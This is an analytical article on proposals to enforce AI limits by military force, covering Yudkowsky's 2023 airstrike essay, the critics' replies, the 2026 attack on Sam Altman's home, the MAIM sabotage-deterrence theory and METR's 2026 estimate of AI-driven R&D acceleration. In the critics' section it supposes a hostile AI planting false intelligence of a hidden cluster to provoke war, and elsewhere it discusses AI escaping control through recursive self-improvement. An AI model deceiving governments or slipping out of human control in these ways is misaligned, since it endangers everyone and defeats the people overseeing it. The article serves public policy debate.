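# Enforcing limits on AI by force: from Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay to MAIM and draft treaties

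## What the 2023 TIME essay asked governments to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who has warned since the early 2000s that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. On March 29, 2023, TIME published an essay in which he asked governments to halt the largest AI projects worldwide and indefinitely, and to be ready to bomb a data center that defied the halt. The idea of limiting AI by military force has stayed in the debate since. In 2025 it appeared in a theory of deterrence between rival powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and in treaties drafted at Yudkowsky's institute.

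That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 under a different name, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realized within about three years that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned to the problem now known as alignment, or how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Around 2020, its leaders grew pessimistic about solving that problem in time. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, they put much of their effort into warning the public.

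Yudkowsky wrote the essay in reply to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which became public the same day. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also wanted large pools of computing power tracked, but said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures at the time, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Yudkowsky thought the pause was better than nothing but did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

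### Why a large training run is hard to hide

A modern AI model consists of a huge collection of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. People in the field call the processing power this takes "compute". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days.

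Everything Yudkowsky proposed depends on that need for hardware. Sastry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, are hard to copy, and that a government can count them, locate them and keep them from a buyer. Very few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

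The buildings are also conspicuous, because a large AI site holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts or more and needs a large cooling plant. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a site's size without visiting it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts and has computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

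### From extinction to an indefinite halt

The signatories of the open letter worried about AI that competes with humans, while Yudkowsky worried about superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If anyone builds it with methods like today's, he thinks the most likely result is that every person on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky argues that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people, or about anything in particular, because training produces "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers." In his view, a system that does not care about people will use the world, including the matter people are made of, for its own goals. Humans could not stop it, any more than a ten-year-old could beat a top chess program. It would not stay inside computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email.

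Yudkowsky argued that engineers could not learn from failure as they normally do, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He saw no adequate plan for getting it right at the first attempt. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. The field had needed more than 60 years to reach the abilities of 2023, and he thought safety could reasonably take at least half as long. The time it took to make AI capable is weak evidence about the time it takes to make it safe, but his conclusion requires only that the work take far longer than six months. He therefore called for a halt with no end date. He argued that it must also be worldwide, because a superintelligence built in any country would kill people in all of them, and because researchers who share the fear keep working on the assumption that others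 would carry on without them.

The case for stopping everything at once depends heavily on the claim that there is no second try. It is less convincing if weaker systems go wrong first in ways that people survive and can study, because developers could then learn from the failures, much as aircraft designers did. Yudkowsky answered that the critical thresholds may not be obvious and that a lab could cross one without noticing.

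### The measures

He asked governments to do the following:

- Shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, and all large training runs.
- Put a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years.
- Track every GPU sold.
- Make multinational agreements immediately, so that the banned work does not move abroad.
- Exempt nobody, including governments and militaries.

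The ceiling on computing power has to fall because better training methods produce the same model with fewer chips, so a fixed limit would permit more dangerous systems each year. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling and no condition under which governments might raise it again.

The refusal to exempt militaries matters for diplomacy as much as for safety. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage, and a secret Pentagon program would make that impossible to believe. He considered one exception, for AIs trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

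Taken literally, closing the clusters would also shut down much of the AI that people already use. Developers run finished models for the public on the same kind of hardware they use for training, and Sastry and colleagues reckon that most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them.

### The two passages on force

In the first of these passages, Yudkowsky supposes that intelligence services report that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster. He writes that governments should then be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

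The strike would hit a data center in a state that never joined the agreement. This is the most unusual part of the proposal, since a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that sign it. Yudkowsky gave no separate instruction for a member that cheats. Member governments would presumably carry out the strike, but he didn't say which ones, who would have to approve it, or whether the United Nations would have a role. The only evidence he mentioned was intelligence, and he set no standard of proof or minimum cluster size.

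Under the essay's proposal, building a rogue data center is enough to trigger the use of force, and nobody has to show that a forbidden training run has begun. Yudkowsky did not explain why, but there is a practical case for acting this early. Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are computing, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and most data centers also do work unrelated to AI. An alliance that waited for proof of a training run might not get it until the run was over.

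Yudkowsky wrote "airstrike" and listed no milder steps to try first, such as a warning, sanctions or sabotage. But he asked governments to "be willing to" strike, and a state that believed they were willing might never start building a rogue datacenter.

In the second passage, Yudkowsky asks governments to tell one another explicitly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also asks them to make it known that nuclear-armed allies will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. The first statement ranks two outcomes, and the ranking follows fairly directly from the rest of the essay, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and the AI catastrophe he predicts would not. The second accepts a risk without specifying its size, which could be one in a thousand or one in three.

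Yudkowsky did not propose a nuclear attack in the essay. Together, the two passages are most naturally read as saying that allies should bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed state and accept that the state might retaliate. But he did not spell out that order of events or expressly rule out using nuclear weapons first. Two days later, after some people had read the passage as a call for nuclear strikes, he wrote that he had not meant that.

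### What a strike depends on

Bombing a data center for this purpose makes sense only if the danger is real, the attackers can find the site, and destroying it prevents the catastrophe instead of postponing it.

Yudkowsky argued that AI is dangerous but did not measure the danger. He acknowledged that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen at a given level of AI ability, so a government would have to act on a judgment that other governments might not share.

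The evidence for detection is stronger, down to a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

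According to Transformer's article, one H100 does the work of about three A100s, so the 25,000 A100s used for GPT-4 equal about 8,300 H100s. A training run on the scale of GPT-4, the open letter's threshold, would now fit in a building slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers could also spread a run over several distant clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing only about 6 megawatts. They recommend tracking chips instead of data centers.

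Whether a strike prevents anything depends on whether the state can rebuild. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a government with money and a supply of chips could replace one fairly soon, perhaps underground or as several smaller sites. Rebuilding is much harder if the alliance controls the chip supply, so the airstrike depends heavily on another item in Yudkowsky's list, the tracking of GPUs. The strike also has to come before the training run is finished. After that, the owner can copy the model elsewhere, and bombs would destroy only the place where it was made.

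### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the decision to strike depends on the size of the danger. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people if there is no strike. Suppose a strike halves this chance and carries a 5% risk of starting a war that kills 2 billion.

The strike then saves, on average, half of *p* × 8 billion lives, or *p* × 4 billion. It also causes, on average, 100 million deaths, which is 5% of 2 billion. On average, it saves more lives than it takes only when *p* is above 100 million divided by 4 billion, or 2.5%.

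| Extinction risk without a strike (*p*) | Average lives saved from AI | Average lives lost to war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 100 million | 60 million lost |
| 2.5% | 100 million | 100 million | zero |
| 95% | 3.8 billion | 100 million | 3.7 billion saved |

Yudkowsky's essay gave no percentage for the risk that AI kills everyone; 95% represents someone about as sure as he sounded. For that person, the airstrike is clearly justified, and would be even if the risk of war were many times higher. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 1%, the same airstrike is a reckless gamble. The two can disagree without either being callous or miscalculating.

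The break-even value of *p* also depends on how much of the risk the strike removes. If the state soon rebuilds, so that the strike removes only a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the break-even value rises from 2.5% to 25%. If the strike removes only a hundredth, it causes more deaths than it prevents even when extinction is otherwise certain. Someone who fully shares Yudkowsky's fear could therefore reject the airstrike simply because it would reduce the risk too little.

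The sum also counts only people now alive. Extinction would prevent every later generation, and counting those people would strengthen the case for the strike. Counting the good the AI might have done would weaken it, as would allowing for errors in the intelligence report. If half of such reports were false alarms, the break-even point would double to 5%. The sum compares bombing only with doing nothing, although sanctions or sabotage might reduce the danger with less risk of war. It leaves out whether the strike is lawful, and that many of the dead would have had no say in building the data center or bombing it. It also treats *p* as a known quantity that one government calculates for everyone, but in practice each nuclear power would make its own estimate and could use it to justify an attack.

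## The backlash and Yudkowsky's replies, 2023 to 2026

The essay came up at the White House the day after TIME published it. In the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter asks whether the government will regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…*, identified him as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die unless there was an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. There was laughter, and Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a process. Doocy also asked whether AI might become self-aware,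 but he did not ask about airstrikes.

The press was more interested in the airstrikes. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics put Yudkowsky's words in its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Futurism also quoted the sentence correctly, but added that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary," a phrase he had not written. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* opened with the claim that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept working on AI. The article later quoted both passages on force accurately.

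In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, comparing people who fear extinction from AI to an apocalypse cult. Without naming Yudkowsky, he wrote that these people wanted restrictions up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war," and later mentioned "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI." Yudkowsky's essay proposed airstrikes but not nuclear strikes, and Andreessen left out the international ban that the airstrikes would enforce.

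Andreessen also asked what test could prove the fear of extinction wrong, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. Those are fair questions, whatever one makes of the passages on force, and Yudkowsky had already conceded that nobody can calculate the thresholds in advance.

### Nuclear strikes and "bombing datacenters"

In a note written on March 31, 2023, and later appended to the TIME essay, Yudkowsky denied suggesting nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign an agreement limiting AI. He meant, he wrote, that allies should be willing to destroy a rogue data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He said the phrase "risk of nuclear exchange" referred to the risk that the other country would start one. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

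This fits the original wording, in which allies risk nuclear war but do not start one. Yudkowsky blamed the confusion on people who had told others what to see in the text, but his own drafting also contributed. He had put an airstrike and a nuclear exchange within a few sentences of each other without saying who would do what, and some readers on forums friendly to him seem to have arrived at the nuclear reading on their own. Vice's headline is closer to the text than the article's first paragraph is, since Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

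Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026 in a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. By then opponents were quoting him as having called for "bombing datacenters," which he described as "two words I did not utter." The quotation is false, though it is partly accurate as a paraphrase, because an airstrike is a bombing. It omits the word "rogue" and his conditions that governments would carry out the strike, against a site that defied a ban, to keep the ban working everywhere else. Someone who hears only the short version might imagine a man with a truck bomb attacking a data center in his own country. Yudkowsky wrote that he had chosen his words in the TIME piece, which he was given one day to write, to exclude that reading.

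### Threatening a nuclear power

Vice also made an objection that holds up even if one reads Yudkowsky correctly. It argued that the United States and China, which it took as the relevant cases, would each treat an airstrike on their territory as the start of a war. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, Vice argued, and was unlikely to ignore an attack on a data center in San Antonio.

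A critic writing for an audience that took AI risk seriously worked this out in more detail by imagining that Xi Jinping declares AI a threat to human existence and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or else China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of the Americans complying below 1%. They would suspect a bluff and expect giving in to bring more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who saw the method work. They would more likely hide their data centers and speed up their AI research, hoping to develop a defense against nuclear weapons. After six months, China would have to either back down, which would make the threat worthless, or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war, and AI would be no less dangerous in either case.

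The example is harsher than Yudkowsky's plan. Xi acts alone and does not have to give up Chinese AI, whereas Yudkowsky's alliance would include several great powers that had already closed their own large clusters and were asking other countries only to do the same. The critic anticipated this objection but thought it made little difference if a country outside the alliance had nuclear weapons and refused to negotiate.

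Yudkowsky's note of March 31 contains a reply of sorts. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs might kill everyone, and that Russia was building a large cluster and threatening nuclear retaliation for any attack on it. He argued that the three would strike anyway because they would see waiting as worse. He said they should announce their intentions clearly and early so that Russia would not wrongly expect them to back down.

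That is a good reason for allies to be explicit once they have decided, but it does not show that Russia would believe them. A government's promise to risk its own cities over a data center is credible only if others can tell how frightened that government is. A Russian leader who found the fear absurd would probably suspect a bluff, just as the Americans would in the other example.

The same critic also argued that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have other options, such as spending trillions on alignment research or cutting the holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. A hostile AI could also exploit the policy by planting false evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed state and letting the great powers fight over it, much as false reports of Iraqi weapons preceded the 2003 invasion. Yudkowsky's 2023 text doesn't answer this objection, because he never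 said how reliable the intelligence would have to be.

### Striking a country that never signed

Some critics compared the proposal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, yet nobody bombed them for staying out. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a country that stayed out would face an airstrike for building a data center. The critic who imagined the Chinese ultimatum gave the example of Uganda training an AI to cure a local disease. Foreign governments would order Uganda to stop under a treaty it had never signed, and bomb it if it refused.

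Yudkowsky conceded much of this. In the March 31 note, he agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called a threat to strike an outsider "extraordinary." He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He argued that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait.

Osirak shows that a state will bomb a building because of what it might later produce, but the comparison is otherwise poor. Iraq belonged to the nonproliferation treaty and Israel did not, so an outsider attacked a member, the reverse of members enforcing a treaty on an outsider. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Historians dispute whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, since Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear work afterwards.

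His other argument is that the ban cannot work without such a threat. If every country had to join voluntarily, he wrote, the plan would not be viable, because a single refusal could undo it. A coalition willing to strike outsiders could go ahead even if Russia stayed out. This follows if one accepts that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, but it does not address the fact that Uganda would have had no part in writing the rule.

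One defender of the idea suggested dividing states into two classes, as the nonproliferation treaty does. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would handle violations among themselves patiently and be much less patient with everyone else. Great powers might well accept airstrikes more readily if they would never be the target. But Russia is one of the five, and Yudkowsky had used it as his example of a country the others might have to bomb.

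### Whether such talk invites private violence

In Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, the editor Mike Solana quoted the words "rogue datacenter" correctly and then drew a comparison with abortion. He wrote that he had never really believed most people who call abortion murder, because someone who thought a factory down the street was killing newborns would plant a bomb there. By the same reasoning, people who expect AI to cause extinction would be either insincere or likely to turn violent.

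Yudkowsky had begun to answer this kind of criticism on March 30, 2023, the day after the essay appeared. He accepted that law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He thought an honest writer should admit this. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he disliked local rules that block new housing but did not endorse shooting a city councilor who enforced them.

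Three years later, the worry about private violence gained a real example. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, according to police, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama of Texas, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). According to court documents quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), Moreno-Gama had written of "our impending extinction."

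Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that, as of July 8, he faced state and federal charges, with a preliminary hearing set for August 19. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Even if he carried out the attack because he feared human extinction, that would not show that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes contributed to it.

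Altman responded with a call to "de-escalate the rhetoric." Casey Newton pointed out in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. If warning of extinction is incitement, the heads of the AI companies have done it too. Newton also mentioned that a few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers.

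### Lawful force and unlawful violence

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack. He argues that people in a well-run state can predict the state's force and therefore avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that nobody will come to arrest them. The force comes from a few sources, such as a country or a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Laws may still be unjust, but living under them is different from living where anyone might attack you at any time. He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, so that Altman would fear only the law and not "fire in the night."

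He also argues that unlawful violence could not stop AI, however desperate the person who commits it:

- A ban has to hold everywhere, as he had argued in 2023, and driving an AI company out of one city leaves the others at work.
- Companies and researchers are replaceable. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had been going to buy, and if Google DeepMind's chief executive tried to shut the company down, Google would replace him.
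- Partial success saves nobody. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. Everyone would die slightly later.

He also writes that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police, and that violent ones lose public support. He compares attacking AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis. This directly answers Solana, since a person can sincerely believe in the danger and still think a bombing wouldn't help.

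Some readers thought the comparison missed how an attacker reasons. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence on AI, and an attacker might hope to gain time or to frighten other executives. Yudkowsky's point about replacement is a fairly good reply to the hope of gaining time. It is weaker against a campaign meant to scare everyone in the field, where he has to rely on disputed evidence that violence backfires. One commenter who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protest does not work but only 40% confident that it backfires. Another suspected that the research is skewed because few scholars want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

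Another commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always punish predictably. The commenter argued that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because the king had broken the rules and Parliament upheld them, and that governments also punish people capriciously. This is a reasonable objection to equating "lawful" with "predictable", and it also applies to airstrikes. A country can avoid a strike only if it knows in advance what counts as a forbidden cluster, and Yudkowsky had not defined this in 2023.

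Yudkowsky gave several reasons for naming airstrikes. States leave some treaties unenforced, and he wanted to make clear that a treaty limiting AI had to be enforced. He thought critics would otherwise have said he had not realized that someone would have to enforce it. He also argued that vague warnings cause wars, citing one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness.

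In 2026, Yudkowsky used the example of North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. He said diplomats should tell North Korea that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut the site down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the war, but he would not let the possibility stop the strike. The order of events is clearer than in 2023 because he explicitly put diplomacy first. The case is also much easier than his 2023 example of Russia, because North Korea would face two far stronger powers acting together, while Russia could destroy any country that attacked it.

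### Whether governments would enforce the law

A longer rebuttal agreed with Yudkowsky that attacks on AI researchers are wrong and stupid, but argued that international law would fail too. North Korea signed the nonproliferation treaty and built the bomb anyway. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in 1994 in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its sovereignty, and Russia later invaded. Governments that issue grave warnings and then back down, it argued, would not scare anyone into closing a data center.

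The author also expected developers to get around a limit on chips by finding methods that need fewer of them or by spreading the work over ordinary servers. A state might also join the treaty and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Its secret program ran for more than 15 years after it joined the treaty banning them, and employed tens of thousands of people. If the most cautious AI company stopped work while an authoritarian state carried on in secret, the ban would make things worse.

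Defenders replied that North Korea signed the treaty 21 years before its first nuclear test, so the treaty may have delayed the test considerably. They doubted that scattered servers could replace a data center, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data very quickly. They were more worried about cheaper training methods, and their only real solution was to restrict that research too.

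The hardest disagreement was over what governments want. Washington and Moscow both had a reason to cooperate because neither expected to come out ahead in a nuclear war. But a government may well expect to come out ahead if it builds superintelligence first, and as long as it believes that, it has a strong motive to cheat. The critic thought this belief was probably mistaken but saw little chance that governments would give it up in time. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that officials do not yet take extinction seriously and would behave very differently if they did.

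## MAIM: the threat of force as deterrence between rival states

A government that expects to win by building superintelligence first gives its rivals a reason to stop it, even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They published the paper in March 2025 and summarized it the same week in a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

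The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat either way

If the rival keeps control of its superintelligence, it can develop new weapons faster than anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues list some that would undermine nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that reveal where missile submarines are hiding, or a missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. If the rival loses control, the AI threatens everyone, including the rival. A government therefore has a strong reason to fear a rival's project whether it thinks AI will obey its makers perfectly or kill everybody, and does not have to settle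 that question, which divides Yudkowsky from his critics.

The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, nominally equal to a million researchers. The argument doesn't depend on so large a gain, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. The paper also argues that people who started a recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

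Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They put China only about six months behind the United States at the time, and thought it could probably steal a model it couldn't build. Its nuclear weapons might also survive an attack by a more advanced opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. A government might act on this forecast without being sure of it, especially when the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

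### Mutual sabotage as the default

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are easy to attack. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as a normal build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished. At first, therefore, states only have to recognize that each can wreck the other's project, and they don't need to negotiate anything.

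The authors give an example of an escalation ladder, with each rung more open and more destructive than the one before:

1. Espionage against AI developers
2. Covert sabotage of a project
3. Overt sabotage, mainly by cyberattack
4. Kinetic attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
5. Broader hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats to things unrelated to AI

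They think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks so as not to need them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think states must work to maintain the standoff. They want states to agree not to fortify their AI data centers, by analogy with a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. That treaty limited missile defenses so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles and neither was tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. In their view, states should also build large data centers far from cities and keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, which may not respond to threats.

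Inspections would help a state distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AIs might eventually do the inspecting, because an AI could examine code on site and report only whether it complied, while a human inspector might leak what they saw. The standoff would ideally end in a slow recursion that several states jointly supervise, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

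This is a lot to ask of governments, which would have to leave some of their most valuable projects open to attack. Great powers accepted such a bargain in the missile defense treaty, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Wildeford and Delaney point out that Washington could refuse the bargain from the start by fortifying its data centers, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

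### What changes from 2023

Yudkowsky justified the airstrike by the danger to everyone alive, whereas under MAIM a state attacks to ensure its own survival. The state doesn't need a treaty or an alliance, can leave ordinary AI development alone, and uses missiles only when quieter methods have failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks and say they are describing a situation, much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without recommending nuclear war. This is only partly convincing, since they also advise states to expand their means of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter on their article who defended the paper conceded this, but distinguished the factual claim that AI projects are vulnerable from the recommendation that states work to keep them vulnerable.

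The paper dismisses a voluntary moratorium. Militaries want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Such a treaty would be "toothless," and states would break it "without the threat of force." This is a good objection to the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested. It does not apply to Yudkowsky's ban, which he proposed to enforce by airstrike if necessary.

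The MAIM paper agrees with Yudkowsky on enforcement, but that does not show that he influenced it. The only work of his it cites is a 2022 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, not the TIME essay. It cites the dialogue for a more aggressive idea, using advanced AI to destroy the world's GPUs, which it contrasts with its own proposal. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, linked the two proposals in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis opened with the TIME essay's sentence about airstrikes before turning to MAIM.

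### Fully automated AI research as a red line

Abecassis took seven conditions for successful deterrence from existing research on the subject:

1. A state can't commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the line.
3. They can explain clearly where it is.
4. They are believably able to carry out the threat.
5. They are believably willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the state would gain.
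7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

He then applied them to fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks had offered as an example of a red line. He first objects that the line comes very late. Once AIs are doing all the research, superintelligence may be close, and a rival might have too little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval at months to years.

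Moving the line earlier, by banning the development of AI that can do AI research, would also restrict ordinary commercial work. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A company can also hand over a little more of its research to AI every month, without any single step that would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear weapons, where the red line is an unmistakable event, a launch.

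Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same nuclear threat to argue that China might not dare to launch a cyberattack on an American AI project. If a vague threat can protect the grid, it may also protect the data centers, and rivals would then lose one of the main weapons that MAIM relies on.

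Abecassis also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can begin with espionage and loosely defined lines, then define them more precisely through talks. That is possible, but the early period, when the lines are vague and the intelligence is poor, would be the most dangerous.

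### What an outsider could see in 2026

A state monitoring a rival's AI research could miss a real advance, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. When the debate began, nobody outside the AI companies had much evidence about how hard such monitoring would be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided some in November 2026.

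METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life." By that account, Anthropic had not crossed the red line but was moving toward it.

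A foreign government that looked only at published models would have seen little of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that from those models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with the models that Anthropic had kept internal. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

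Spies might obtain that evidence anyway, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But the data would not settle the matter. METR had the company's cooperation, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it did not have unrestricted access. METR still would not have been surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as 3 times. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

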